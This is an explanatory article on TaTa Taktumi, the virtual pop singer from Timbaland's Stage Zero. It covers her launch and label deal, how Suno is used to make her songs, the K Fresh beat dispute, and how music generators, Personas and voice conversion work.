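# TaTa Taktumi, the virtual singer Timbaland made with AI

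## Timbaland, Suno and the launch of TaTa Taktumi

TaTa Taktumi is a pink-haired virtual pop singer from Stage Zero, an entertainment company that the American record producer Timbaland started with two partners in 2025. A virtual singer is a performer presented to the public as a drawn or computer-generated character, whether the voice is human or synthetic. Virtual singers don't have to involve AI, and people sing the songs of the cartoon band Gorillaz, for example, but AI plays a large part in TaTa's case. Her makers work with Suno, an AI music generator that produces recorded music, often with singing, from a text description, lyrics or an uploaded recording. Stage Zero announced her in June 2025, released her first single that October and signed her to a record label in March 2026. The company at first called her an autonomous artist, but by the time of the label deal the term was "hybrid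 artist", with a real, unnamed performer behind the character.

TaTa drew a good deal of attention, mostly because Timbaland was presenting her.

### Timbaland and his work for Suno

Timothy Mosley, known as Timbaland, comes from Norfolk, Virginia. He broke through in 1996, when he produced most of *One in a Million*, the second album by the R&B singer Aaliyah. A year later he produced all of *Supa Dupa Fly*, the first album by the rapper Missy Elliott. He also produced Jay-Z's "Big Pimpin'" and Justin Timberlake's "Cry Me a River" and "SexyBack". He has won four Grammys. Much of the appeal of his beats came from the odd sounds he put into them. NewsOne's *Timbaland Starting An AI Record Label Is Bad For Music* (2025) mentions baby coos, Godzilla shrieks and percussion he made with his mouth.

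That history made his support valuable to a company selling machine-made music. A common complaint about such music is that it sounds generic, and few people would say that of Timbaland's best work. He was also known for guiding singers early in their careers, including Aaliyah and Elliott, which let him present an AI singer as another protégée. He called the project "artist development, re-engineered".

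Suno, based in Cambridge, Massachusetts, opened its song generator to the public in December 2023. It turns a written or spoken prompt into a complete song with vocals. Users can also upload their own recordings and have Suno build a whole song around them or work on the existing idea as directed, according to The Smash Magazine's *Timbaland Introduces His Latest Protégée, An A.I. Pop Singer*, a partial repost of a New York Times interview.

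Suno's upload feature won Timbaland over because he had a vast archive of beats, which the software could extend and rework endlessly. Rolling Stone India's *Timbaland Embraces AI Music Production, Announces Partnership with Start-Up Suno* reported that he used Suno for more than ten hours a day in 2024, mostly typing descriptions of what he wanted done to old beats. He was a customer before he had any formal tie to the company.

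Timbaland's formal role at Suno dates from 22 October 2024. *Timbaland Becomes Strategic Advisor to Leading AI Music Company Suno* (2024), the company's announcement on PR Newswire, presents the partnership and his appointment as strategic adviser as a single step. Rolling Stone India called the post "creative advisor". His stated duties sound substantial, covering both day-to-day product development and creative direction, but the visible part of his work was promotion. He previewed a single, "Love Again", exclusively on Suno and judged a contest in which users remixed it for more than $100,000 in prizes.

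It is not publicly known whether or how Suno compensates Timbaland for his advice. The announcement mentions neither pay nor shares, but start-ups often pay advisers in shares, so he may hold some. If he does, he would profit directly from Suno's growth, which matters a little when weighing his praise of the software.

Suno needed Timbaland's endorsement at the time. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno, with a $500m valuation, has admitted training its AI on copyrighted music*, investors had valued the company at $500 million, but the three major record groups had been suing it since June 2024 over the recordings it used to train its model. In the week of Timbaland's appointment, about 13,500 signatories, including Thom Yorke of Radiohead and Björn Ulvaeus of ABBA, demanded that AI companies stop training on copyrighted work. MusicRadar's *This is not something to be afraid of*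 remarked that Timbaland seemed out of step with them.

Timbaland has continued to support Suno. He publicly backed its November 2025 settlement with Warner Music, one of the three groups, and San Antonio Observer's *Timbaland, Suno And Warner Forge New Era Of AI Artist Power* counts him among the platform's top ambassadors. Suno has also become more accepted since he joined. Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026) reported that by September 2026 Suno was releasing models made with Warner and the music company BMG, under agreements that share revenue with rightsholders.

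### Stage Zero and "A-pop"

Timbaland founded Stage Zero, a separate company from Suno, with Zayd Portillo and Rocky Mudaliar. Portillo is Timbaland's creative partner and describes himself as an AI music strategist. Mudaliar is a film producer whose credits include *Bisping* and *Breaking Olympia*. He first met Timbaland to talk about a documentary on Timbaland's career.

Whatever the ownership, Stage Zero is not fully separate from Suno, and TaTa also serves as an advertisement for Suno's generator. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Timbaland launches AI music company Stage Zero, with first AI artist, TaTa*, Portillo also advises Suno on music AI integration, so two of Stage Zero's three founders have had advisory roles at the company whose software makes their singer's music. Stage Zero's publicity for the first single also promised that the song would be available on Suno.

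The founders described their plans in an interview with Rolling Stone, which Rolling Stone India also carried under the title *Timbaland's New Artist Is Young, Photogenic — and Not Human*. TaTa was to be the first of many characters who would post on social media, appear in music videos made with AI video tools, and eventually become influencers and star in films and television shows. Songs would be only part of the business, because the company would own the characters and could hire them out for any work that earns celebrities money.

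Mudaliar defended the idea by comparing it to the rise of YouTubers. Ten years earlier, he said, it would have sounded ridiculous to suggest that they could become bigger than actors, and now they are among the biggest stars in the world. The comparison is a fair warning against dismissing a new kind of celebrity too early. But YouTubers won their audiences largely as real people talking to a camera, so their success is weak evidence that the public will take to characters designed by a company. The cast has also been slow to arrive, and TaTa is still the only member publicly reported.

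Timbaland and Portillo may not have planned for her to be first, either. Portillo told Rolling Stone that they had a lot of unfinished music, and that the songs with TaTa's voice were "getting finished faster" than the rest. The New York Times interview has a tidier account, in which the singer began in Timbaland's mind.

The founders gave the music a new genre name, A-pop, which Mudaliar said stood for "artificial pop". The name echoes K-pop, the Korean pop industry, and like K-pop it refers to where the music comes from rather than how it sounds. The founders' definition doesn't specify a tempo, an instrument or a style of singing, and the New York Times found in TaTa's first single the sparse, haunting rhythm and odd flow of Timbaland's earlier records. So A-pop is better understood as a brand that Stage Zero hopes others will adopt. It would become a genre in the ordinary sense only if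 other acts took up the name and listeners could recognize their songs by ear.

In the launch statement, Timbaland denied that TaTa was an avatar or a character and called her a "living, learning, autonomous music artist built with AI". Mudaliar spoke of future artists made of code and robotics. But the founders' own account of their work showed from the start that she was not autonomous in any usual sense. In the Rolling Stone interview, they described uploading Timbaland's demos (rough recordings of musical ideas) and adding lyrics that people had written. The word "autonomous" was promotional, and by the following spring the makers had replaced it with "hybrid".

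### From the announcement to "Not So Bad"

Stage Zero announced itself and TaTa in a press release on 5 June 2025. The Rolling Stone interview followed at once, and Rolling Stone India ran it on 6 June. The singer was then called only "TaTa", and a debut single was due "soon". Hostile reactions also came quickly. By 17 June the American public broadcaster NPR had published an essay against the project, which Michigan Public carried as *Timbaland's AI music project is a ghost in a misguided machine* (2025).

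The single promised "soon" came out four months later, in October, as "Glitch x Pulse". The company had released a trailer for the music video in mid-July, and Out Loud Culture's *Trailer* (2025) gives the song's title as "Pulse x Glitch".

Reports disagree on when the "Glitch x Pulse" video came out. The Express Tribune's *Timbaland unveils AI star TaTa Taktumi in soulless new music video* (2025), published on 15 October, gives the date as the 14th. Bombshell by Bleu's *Timbaland & AI Pop Artist TaTa Debut “Glitch X Pulse”* and Particle.news' *Timbaland's Stage Zero Debuts AI Artist TaTa With 'Glitch x Pulse' Video* both date it to 10 October, though Particle.news is a news aggregator and may only be repeating another source. The 10th is very likely right because it was a Friday, the music industry's usual day for new releases, while the 14th was a Tuesday. A reporter writing on the 15th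 could easily have mistaken the day the video began to spread for its release date.

A second single, "Rack It Up", came out on 5 December 2025. It pairs TaTa with Fivio Foreign, a Brooklyn rapper who made his name in 2019 with "Big Drip". The encyclopedia entry *Fivio Foreign* gives the release date, citing the song's Spotify page. The collaboration was useful to Stage Zero because it put the character on a record with a rapper who had his own following.

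The New York Times interview took place around the same time, in the last three months of 2025, because its text mentions the October single as already out and places Timbaland's October 2024 appointment at Suno in "last fall". Timbaland and both of his partners appeared on the video call. According to the fan site The Timbaland Passion's *TaTa Taktumi & Timbaland Are Cooking Up A Full A.I. Album*, he confirmed that a full TaTa album was under way. The interview also revealed that a real person was behind the digital character, which nobody had said at the launch.

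Pacific Music Group signed TaTa on 25 March 2026 for recordings and for management in Asia. The singer Ne-Yo and three partners had launched the Hong Kong company the previous November. The announcement said that the person behind TaTa is of Filipino heritage but did not name her. Music Business Worldwide's *Timbaland's AI artist TaTa Taktumi signs with Ne-Yo's Pacific Music Group* reported the signing and recounted TaTa's earlier history, including the June 2025 launch and the October single.

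TaTa got a record deal and a new round of promotion in March 2026, more than nine months after the launch. Two singles were already out, and the existence of a human performer had already been reported.

When Pacific Music Group released "Not So Bad" in late May 2026, the promotion gave readers no reason to suspect that TaTa had an earlier career. The song is about using AI, and its message is that the artistic intention still comes from people. Bandwagon's *AI-powered hybrid artist Tata Taktumi unveils single 'Not So Bad'* called her "emerging". A press text by Julie, *Tata Taktumi Debuts 'Not So Bad' With Creative Direction From Timbaland*, called her "a new voice" stepping into the spotlight and described the single as a debut. It was at least her third single, though it might count as a debut in a narrower sense, because it was her first under the new label and the first that her makers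 marketed by emphasizing a human singer's own vocals.

As far as public reports show, the album had not appeared by early December 2026, and no later single has attracted notice. Over the summer, a run of articles treated the 2025 launch as current. The Chinese portal Sina carried one of them, *首位“纯血”AI艺人诞生，虚拟偶像迎来分水岭* (李, 2026), on 13 June 2026. Its headline announces the birth of the first "pure-blood" AI artist. The article says that Timbaland had "recently" presented TaTa and wrongly names her coming first single as "Her". It reads as if it were written in June 2025 and may be a late reprint.

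Two more articles followed on 17 August, Gouin-Peyrot's (2026) *Ces deux artistes mondialement connus assument de proposer de la musique générée par IA*, in French, and PCWPlus' *Az AI zene hivatalosan is elérte a mainstreamet*, in Hungarian. Both covered that week's news that the rapper Tyga had admitted AI generated the retro synthesizers on his latest project. They presented TaTa as a second example of the same trend, though Stage Zero had introduced her fourteen months earlier.

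## How the songs are made with Suno

The founders said at the launch that Suno extends an uploaded demo and the team then adds the lyrics, according to Rolling Stone India. Other accounts describe how Timbaland prompts the software, chooses among its results and edits them. Judging by public reports, nobody has released the prompts, the demo or the rejected versions of any TaTa song, so what is known about how much each step contributes comes mostly from the makers themselves.

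### From a demo to "Glitch x Pulse"

According to NextShark's *Timbaland debuts an AI-generated ‘Asian’ pop singer*, Stage Zero starts by making a conventional demo in Timbaland's studio, then uploads its stems, the separate tracks for drums, bass and so on. Timbaland told Rolling Stone in 2024 that he always started from human-made audio. Rolling Stone India reported that he didn't use Suno's option to make a song from text alone, and had turned an unaccompanied vocal snippet by the singer Chrissean Rock into a full song.

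Timbaland may not have played the human-made material himself. Glover (2025), in *Timbaland Shows How He's Using AI to Change the Music Industry Forever*, describes a video in which Timbaland picks loops from his library in Ableton, a program for recording and arranging music. Many of the loops come from loopmakers he trusts. Glover wrote the article from the video with the help of AI, so its details deserve some caution, but it has the fullest account of the later steps.

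Timbaland sends the audio to Suno with a prompt. He calls this "verbalizing music", and The Timbaland Passion quotes his example of a snare drum with "a fat bottom with 30 dBs of low end". The number can't be literal, since a boost of 30 decibels would multiply the sound's amplitude by more than thirty and ruin most drum tracks. A prompt makes some kinds of sound more likely, but it doesn't set levels as a mixing desk does. According to Glover, Timbaland experiments with word order and even capital letters. Michigan Public noted that he asked a Rolling Stone writer not to publish his prompts because he feared copyright might not protect them.

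Suno returns several versions, which can change more than the demo's sound quality. Timbaland told the New York Times that the software adds to his melody and has given him song structures he wouldn't have thought of. In Science Friday's *AI music breaking onto charts*, he compares it to an assistant he asks to rearrange his drums. "Assistant" understates the role he describes, since a human collaborator who supplied new melody and structure would normally expect a writing credit.

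The lyrics come next. Nobody can paste new words into a finished vocal, so either Suno generates the singing again with the new text or a person records it. (Whose voice ended up on the records is a separate question, and the makers' answer to it has changed.)

Reports differ on who writes the lyrics. MusicRadar's *TaTa is a living, learning, autonomous music artist built with AI* says Timbaland adds his own or generates them with AI, while Rolling Stone and NextShark both say that people write them. MusicRadar's article appeared before any TaTa song was out and takes its quotations from other outlets, so its account is probably a loose paraphrase. For "Glitch x Pulse", Particle.news lists Zayd Portillo, Alice Aera, Emily Haber and Brandon Avila as the credited lyricists. The credit doesn't prove that they worked without a chatbot, but any of them could contradict the claim that people wrote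 the lyrics if it were false.

In the last step, Timbaland brings the audio back into Ableton, where he adjusts the balance of frequencies, layers sounds and adds effects. He may then upload the result and start again. In Ableton, a producer can make precise changes, such as raising the bass by exactly three decibels without changing anything else.

"Glitch x Pulse" has two contrasting halves, but published descriptions disagree on their order. In Particle.news' summary, TaTa first raps over sparse electronic bass drums, then a short beatbox break leads into melodic pop. Ratings Game Music's *Timbaland Introduces Hybrid Artist Tata Taktumi with New Single “Pulse X Glitch”* (2025), which reverses the song's title, describes a danceable first half with a high-pitched chorus and a heavier second half in which she raps about wealth and power.

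The title probably follows the order of the halves. The July trailer also used "Pulse x Glitch", and Out Loud Culture quotes TaTa urging listeners in it to "come check my pulse". So "Pulse" is probably the melodic part and "Glitch" the rap, and the makers seem to have swapped them, or to have used one order for the audio and another for the video. If so, somebody joined two pieces to make the song, which takes a few minutes in Ableton. The beatbox break sounds like the mouth percussion on Timbaland's older records and could come straight from his demo, but no public account distinguishes the demo's sounds from Suno's.

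The New York Times interview puts the human share of the creative work at 80 to 85 percent, but there is no agreed way to measure such a share. The figure is plausible if you count tasks, since people make the demo, write the prompts and lyrics, choose the version and mix it. Even so, Suno could have generated most of the sound a listener hears.

### How a generator predicts music

Digital sound is a list of numbers called samples, each giving the position of the sound wave at one instant. A second of music takes tens of thousands of them. Predicting every sample of a song would be very slow, so most generators work on a much shorter description of the sound. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which an encoder compresses the recording, a model learns to produce new sequences in the compressed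 form, and a decoder turns those sequences into sound. In many systems the compressed form consists of audio tokens, numbers that each stand for a short slice of sound.

MusicGen, an instrumental generator that Meta released in 2023, is old by the standards of the field, but it is a useful example because its developers published the design. It works with sound at 32,000 samples a second (32 kHz). The encoder divides each second into 50 frames of 640 samples and describes each frame with four tokens. Each token identifies one entry in a table of 2,048. The first gives the closest rough match to the frame, the second corrects the remaining error, and the other two refine it further. Together, the four tokens can describe about 17.6 trillion different frames.

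The saving is large. Three minutes of music contain 180 × 32,000 = 5,760,000 samples but only 180 × 50 × 4 = 36,000 tokens, which makes the sequence 160 times shorter. (MusicGen itself worked in windows of 30 seconds, so it had to build a piece of that length by continuing from one window into the next.)

The model then treats music much as a chatbot's model treats text and predicts one token after another. The term for this is autoregression, and the formula is:

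p(x | c) = ∏ₜ p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, c)

Here x is the whole sequence of tokens, xₜ is the token at position t, and x₁ to xₜ₋₁ are the tokens before it. The condition c is everything the user supplies (the prompt, the lyrics and any uploaded audio). The vertical bar means "given", p is a probability, and ∏ₜ means multiplying the terms for all positions. So the probability of a whole song is the probability of its first token, times that of the second given the first, and so on. If the first three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, that opening has a probability of 0.01.

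Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, until the model gives high probability to the tokens that come next in real recordings. To make a new song, the software draws a token at random according to the predicted probabilities, adds it to the sequence and repeats. MusicGen saves time by predicting one token for each of the four levels of detail at every step, with each level starting one step after the one before. Three minutes of music would take 9,003 steps instead of 36,000.

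Such a system can use an uploaded demo in at least two ways. It can convert the demo into tokens and place them at the start of the sequence, so that the model continues the demo as if the two were one recording. It can also extract only certain features of the demo. For example, one version of MusicGen accepts a chromagram, which records the pitches that sound at each moment but not the instruments that play them, and generates new music that follows the tune. The first method corresponds roughly to extending a demo, and the second to restyling it. Which method Suno uses for each feature isn't public.

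### Diffusion, the main alternative

Diffusion models don't build a song from beginning to end. They start with random noise covering the whole excerpt and turn it into music over a number of steps. In training, software takes the compressed version of a real recording and mixes noise into it:

hₜ = αₜh₀ + σₜε

In this formula, h₀ is the clean compressed recording, ε is random noise, and hₜ is the mixture. The numbers αₜ and σₜ set the amounts of music and noise in it. The letter t now marks the stage of the noising process, not the position in the song. The model learns to estimate ε from the mixture and the condition c. Once it can do this well, the software can start from noise alone, remove a little at each step and pass the result to a decoder.

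Flow matching, a closely related method, trains the model to predict the direction that leads from the noise to the music. Both methods update the entire excerpt at every step, so a longer song doesn't require more steps, though each step takes more computing. With either method, a model trained for the purpose can also regenerate a chosen region and leave the rest in place, which makes repairs convenient. Modrzejewski and colleagues cite one comparison that used the same data and model design for both approaches and found neither approach better overall.

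Many newer song generators combine a token model with a diffusion or flow model. The token model first writes a plan, which may be a melody, a score or a rough sketch in tokens, and the second model then produces the detailed sound. The second model is usually trained on clean plans from real songs, but in use it gets the first model's imperfect ones, so the sound quality drops unless the developers have prepared it for mistakes.

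### Open song generators in 2025 and 2026

Full songs are harder to generate than instrumentals because the words have to fit the singing, the voice has to stay the same and the accompaniment has to follow both for several minutes. Commercial services managed this first, and open models, whose weights anyone can download, followed in 2025. The table lists some of these systems, with figures that Modrzejewski and colleagues collected from the developers' own reports.

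| Model | Method | Longest song | Training music | Faster than playback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YuE (2025) | tokens, with separate tracks for voice and accompaniment | 5 minutes | undisclosed | slower or not timed |
| ACE-Step (2025) | flow matching | 4 minutes | 100,000 hours | yes |
| HeartMuLa (2026) | tokens | 6 minutes | 100,000 hours | slower or not timed |
| Muse (2026) | tokens | about 4 minutes | 7,800 hours, licensed or synthetic | slower or not timed |
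| ACE-Step 1.5 (2026) | plan, then sound | 10 minutes | undisclosed | yes |

The team that made YuE released its successor, YuE2, in September 2026. YuE2 generates an editable score before it produces any sound, so a musician could in principle correct the notes first. Its license doesn't allow commercial use, which would rule it out for a company like Stage Zero.

How these models compare with Suno depends heavily on who tests them and how. The *WanSong v1.0 Technical Report* (2026) reports melody scores on the benchmark SongBench, where higher is better. WanSong scored 7.02, Suno v5 6.98, Suno v5.5 6.76, and LeVo, a model whose developers released its weights and later withdrew them, 4.60. WanSong's developers ran the comparison. Suno v5.5 also scored below v5 on arrangement and musicality, so either it got worse in these respects or the benchmark doesn't measure well what Suno was improving.

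LeVo fares much better in *CMI-RewardBench* (2026), which ranks generators by pairwise comparisons and counts both LeVo and ACE-Step as competitive. For songs made without an audio prompt, Suno v5 came second in following instructions and third in musicality. Together, the tests suggest Suno was near the top in early and mid-2026 but not clearly ahead of other commercial services. The gap between Suno and the open models is uncertain, and both tests predate Suno's current version. Stage Zero could probably have made similar songs with a competitor's software.

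### What Suno has disclosed

Suno hasn't published a technical report on its song generator, and Modrzejewski and colleagues list the architecture as undisclosed for versions v3 to v6. But its chief executive, Mikey Shulman, describes the general approach in *Suno's Mikey Shulman*, a Sequoia Capital podcast interview. He says that the company models raw sound waves instead of building in music theory, and that it chose autoregression over diffusion because it wanted full songs more than crisp short clips.

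The company's earlier work suggests the same thing. Suno began with text-to-speech, and the podcast interview *Making Transformers Sing* has a chapter on its early speech models, Bark and Parakeet. Suno released Bark openly in April 2023, so the model's design is known. Its first stage turns text into tokens that represent the content of the speech, the second turns those into coarse audio tokens, and the third adds the finer ones. Bark could also generate laughter and a little singing.

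Suno's song generator therefore likely started as a token model of the same family, but it's unclear whether v6 still is one. Shulman's reason for avoiding diffusion has weakened, since flow-matching models now make full songs in seconds, and several developers moved to combined designs in 2026. A company could truthfully call a combined system autoregressive if its first half predicts tokens.

Suno discloses even less about the recordings it trained on. Constantin (2026) points out in *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue* that the company names its partners for v6 but doesn't say which catalogues it used, how much music they included or how it did the training.

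### What the user controls and what stays chance

Suno introduced v6 on 9 September 2026 in three variants. Paying subscribers can use the standard model or v6-wild, which gives less predictable results, and everyone can use the faster v6-mini. *Introducing v6* (Shulman, 2026) lists the new controls. Users can change one section of a song with a plain-language instruction, such as giving the chorus to a gospel choir. They can replace a single word of the lyrics, combine the vocals from one of their songs with the drums from another, or isolate a guitar riff and build a beat around it. Prompts can include audio, images and video as well as text.

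Most of this would have been useful for TaTa's early songs, but Timbaland had cruder tools in 2025. He used the Covers feature, which remakes an existing track in a new style, and MusicRadar described a Suno video in which he restyled his own single "Love Again" several times. By June 2025 the song editor accepted uploads of up to eight minutes and had three sliders, which set how strange the result should be, how structured, and how close to the reference. Shulman's post on v6 doesn't mention the sliders, so it's unclear whether they work the same way there.

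Even with many controls, the user doesn't fully determine the result. A token model draws each token at random and a diffusion model starts from random noise, so the same prompt and the same demo normally give a different song each time. Controls only make some results more likely than others. In diffusion models, for example, a setting called guidance makes the output follow the prompt more closely but also makes the results less varied. When asked to change only the chorus, a model may alter other things too. Researchers have developed separate tests for what an edit leaves intact.

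Timbaland likes Suno partly for its randomness, since the ideas he praises are the ones he didn't have himself. That randomness also makes selection a large part of his job. A producer who keeps one of twenty generated versions has made a creative decision, though a different one from writing the melody.

The Suno models used to make the first singles may no longer be available. Suno announced that it would retire its earlier models as it rolled out v6, and "Glitch x Pulse" and "Rack It Up" both predate v6 by at least nine months. To revise the songs with AI, the team would probably have to use a model that produces somewhat different sounds.

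### The K Fresh beat

Suno's output can follow an uploaded recording too closely. In June 2025, days after Stage Zero announced TaTa, Timbaland posted a demonstration of his method that used a beat by the producer K Fresh Music without permission. According to Hot 97's *Timbaland Accused Of Stealing Producers’ Beats To Train A.I*, the beat still carried K Fresh's producer tag, a short audio signature that producers use to mark their work. Suno turned the beat into a new version featuring the rapper C-Red. In an NPR essay carried by Michigan Public, a critic called the result "a flagrant facsimile of the original".

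The restyling feature had worked as intended. It is meant to preserve the recognizable parts of a recording, and it does so whether or not the user owns the music. Suno addressed ownership only in its terms of use, which require users to own what they upload.

K Fresh and his attorney, Ryan Schmidt, published an open letter on 20 June and gave Timbaland and Suno 24 hours to respond. Stereogum's *Timbaland Apologizes To Producer Amid AI Record Label Controversy* lists their five demands: a public apology, proof that the music was gone from Suno's model and training data, a plan to prevent further cases, a way for artists to opt out, and a promise to use no unlicensed music in future demonstrations.

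Timbaland apologized less than four hours later. He wrote that an artist had sent him the song and that he had believed the artist owned all of it. He said he hadn't released the remix or made money from it, and that he had taken the post down. He accepted that he should have checked but maintained that he hadn't broken the law. AllHipHop's *Timbaland Apologies To Producer, Averting All-Out AI War* quotes his lawyer, Tynia Coats, who conceded that the upload violated Suno's terms and said the audio was no longer on the platform.

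The explanation is believable because rappers often record over other people's beats, but it's a weak excuse for Timbaland. He has made beats for three decades, knows how their ownership works, and was advising the company whose rule he broke. His apology fully met only the first of the five demands.

Suno now screens uploaded audio and lyrics for unauthorized use, according to Shulman. He doesn't explain how the screening works. If it compares uploads with a database of known recordings, as such systems commonly do, it will catch a hit song much more reliably than a beat a little-known producer posted on TikTok.

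### Did submitted demos train the AI?

K Fresh's letter also claimed that his music was now permanently part of Suno's model. This doesn't follow from the upload. When a user uploads a recording as a guide, it becomes part of the condition c in the formula above. It affects the songs the user generates from it but doesn't change the model's weights. Training does change the weights, so it can affect every later user's songs.

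An upload can still end up in training if the company keeps the file and includes it in a later run. Removing the file afterward doesn't undo that, because the weights have already changed. Timbaland similarly wrote in his response that the law doesn't require companies to delete what an AI has learned from removed content. It isn't publicly known whether K Fresh's beat was ever used in training. The letter was right to ask for proof, but it presented as fact something only Suno could confirm.

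Independent artists had been sending Timbaland music for about two years, and after the TaTa announcement one fan wondered whether he had used all of it "to train his AI model". XXL's *Do We Need Another AI Rapper?* reported the comment and Timbaland's reply on Threads: "I don't train ai off y'all music."

The denial is probably strictly true. There is no public sign that Timbaland has his own model, and "Baby Timbo", which may sound like one, is his nickname for Suno. Submissions alone would also be far too little music to build a song generator. Ten thousand three-minute demos come to 500 hours, while Muse, the smallest case in the table above, used 7,800 hours. The demos would be enough to adapt an existing model to a certain style, which takes much less music, but no evidence has emerged that he or Stage Zero did this.

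His reply doesn't cover the uploads, however. Glover's article describes him making at least three remixes of a song that an artist named London Hill had sent him, and the K Fresh beat came to him in another artist's song. The fans who worried about their submissions were right that Timbaland put some of the music people sent him into an AI system. He hasn't said how many other submissions he uploaded, and his assurance about his own conduct doesn't show whether Suno later trained on any of them.

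## Whose voice is on the recordings

TaTa's makers said in 2025 that Suno had generated her voice, and in 2026 that a woman sings. Both accounts can be true because they refer to different songs, but no outsider has confirmed either. Stage Zero hasn't released any session recordings, and the performer's name isn't public.

### From "autonomous" to "hybrid"

The first account dates from the launch in June 2025. Timbaland came across the voice in a song that Suno generated and liked it enough to keep it. Rolling Stone India quotes him as saying, "Yo, this voice, it's amazing." To use it again, he turned to Suno's Persona feature, which saves the voice and style of one generated song for reuse in others. By this account, nobody cast a singer or designed this particular voice in advance. Music Business Worldwide repeated the story at the time.

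Timbaland's launch statement was consistent with this account. He mentioned no performer, called TaTa an autonomous artist, and said she wasn't an avatar, which would normally represent somebody.

Three months later, Timbaland told Variety that TaTa "ain't what people think" and that he didn't want to give too much away, as Blake reports in *Timbaland Blasted For Appearing In A.I. Artist's Music Video*. This is probably the interview that REVOLT dates to 18 September. He may have meant the performer, but he was also talking about his plans for a franchise, so the remark could have been an ordinary teaser.

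Descriptions of TaTa differed when her first single came out in October. Ratings Game Music called her "the world's first hybrid artist" on 9 October and placed her "at the mic", without explaining which part of her was human. According to The Smash Magazine, Stage Zero was then presenting her as a native of AI, and Bombshell by Bleu still called her an AI pop star on 20 October. The word "hybrid" probably came from Stage Zero's publicity, since her makers later used the same term and a reviewer is unlikely to have chosen it by chance. If so, the company had begun to change how it described her before the New York Times interview.

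According to Music Business Worldwide, the Times feature from late 2025 reported that a real person was behind the digital persona. In the interview, one of the makers said of the collaboration between people and AI, "It's a hybrid," as quoted in The Timbaland Passion. Neither point establishes who sang, because the person behind a digital character can be a singer, a dancer or a model, and "hybrid" could describe only the workflow.

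When Pacific Music Group signed TaTa in March 2026, it presented her as the first "part human" AI artist and said that the performer was of Filipino heritage and wished to stay private. Jonathan Serbin, the company's chief executive, spoke of "revealing her human identity", but the announcement didn't name her. The company also didn't state that she had sung on either of the two singles already out. It referred to "the human voice and perspective at the heart of the music", which literally means that a person sang on them, but "voice" next to "perspective" is often figurative.

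The first plain claim about the singing came with "Not So Bad". Manila Bulletin's *Tata Taktumi embraces AI as creative partner on new single* (2026) reported on 1 June that the song features TaTa's "actual vocals". It described the performer as Filipino-American and, citing the label, said she had started as a dancer through the network of the Jabbawockeez, a masked American dance crew, before taking up singing. Tapaganao's *Tata Taktumi fuses human talent, AI production in new single* (2026) gave the same account a week later.

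Each account suited the business when it was given. In June 2025 a pop star with nobody behind her was newsworthy, and by the spring of 2026, after months of criticism, a human singer was easier to sell. This is a reason to check both accounts against the technology and the dates.

### How a Persona holds on to a voice

A text prompt can't specify one singer. "Young woman, bright pop voice" fits many voices, and a generator produces one of them by chance along with the rest of the song. Running the same prompt again produces what sounds like a different singer. A producer who likes a generated voice therefore needs a way to refer back to it.

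Suno introduced Personas for this purpose in October 2024, at first for paying subscribers. Saadeddine, in *Introducing Personas*, loosely describes the feature as a way to save the "essence" of a song, meaning its vocals, style and mood. The user makes a Persona from a finished song and selects that Persona when starting another. Suno then fills the new song's style box with the old song's style description, according to the company's *What are Personas?* So a Persona carries over more than the voice. This may be one reason the TaTa songs were "getting finished faster" than the others, as Portillo put it, since each one started with several decisions already made.

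Suno hasn't explained how the feature works inside the model, but developers have two common methods. One is to place a passage of the old song, encoded as audio tokens, before the new one. A model that predicts what comes next will usually continue with the same singer, because singers in real recordings rarely change mid-song. The other is to use a separate network to turn the old vocal into an embedding, a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers that describes the voice. The generator receives this list at every step. Both methods make the saved voice part of the condition c in p(x | c). The model's weights stay the same, but the saved voice becomes much more likely, though not certain, to appear in the new song.

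Embeddings also offer a way to measure how far a voice drifts. If a and b are the embeddings of two vocals, their cosine similarity is:

sim(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results, and the bottom line divides by the lengths of the two lists as vectors. A score of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 24/25 = 0.96, which would count as very similar, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) score 0.

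In 2025, vocals made with Suno's Personas feature varied from song to song. Jack Righteous, a blog for Suno users, reports that Suno updated the feature that December to make vocals more consistent, but warns that a Persona still doesn't guarantee a perfect copy. MusicRadar was more optimistic when TaTa launched, expecting fine-tuning to perfect the virtual vocalist. "Glitch x Pulse" came out in October and "Rack It Up" on 5 December, so the team almost certainly made both with the older version. If Suno generated those vocals, somebody probably had to discard takes in which TaTa sounded like another singer.

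Personas are also public unless the user makes them private. If Timbaland had left his public, any subscriber could have made songs with TaTa's voice. Nobody has reported such songs, and a company that wants to own its characters had a strong reason to make the persona private.

### Voice conversion

A Persona generates new singing, whereas voice conversion makes an existing recording of one singer sound like another while keeping the melody and words the same. The composer Holly Herndon, whom Michigan Public cites as a more thoughtful user of AI than most, trained a model on her own voice and built Holly+, a tool that lets other people sing as her. At one demonstration, the artist Mat Dryhurst sang and the output was in Herndon's voice.

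Most systems work in four steps:

1. A model trained on large amounts of speech goes through the recording in slices of about 20 milliseconds and describes the vowel or consonant in each. The slices keep their order, so the singer's timing and phrasing survive. The description leaves out as much as possible of what is peculiar to that singer.
2. A pitch tracker measures the fundamental frequency of each slice, which is how many times a second the singer's vocal folds open and close. The resulting curve contains the melody, with every slide and vibrato.
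3. The software brings in the timbre of the target voice, the quality that lets a listener tell two singers apart on the same note. It takes this from an embedding or from a model trained on that voice.
4. A synthesizer combines words, pitch and timbre into a new recording.

In symbols, if x is the original recording and y the converted one:

y = G(C(x), 2^(n/12) · F(x), s)

C(x) describes the words and phrasing, F(x) is the pitch curve, s is the target voice, G is the synthesizer, and n is the number of semitones by which the melody is shifted. If a man sings the G below middle C, at 196 Hz, setting n to 12 raises the note an octave, to 392 Hz. Anybody on TaTa's team could therefore have sung a guide vocal, whatever their range.

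Training G requires only recordings of the target voice. The software extracts the words and pitch from each recording and adjusts G until G can rebuild the original from them. Because C(x) contains little about who is singing, G has to learn the target voice's timbre, which it then applies to anyone's words and pitch. The separation is never perfect, so some of the first singer's accent and breathing usually remains.

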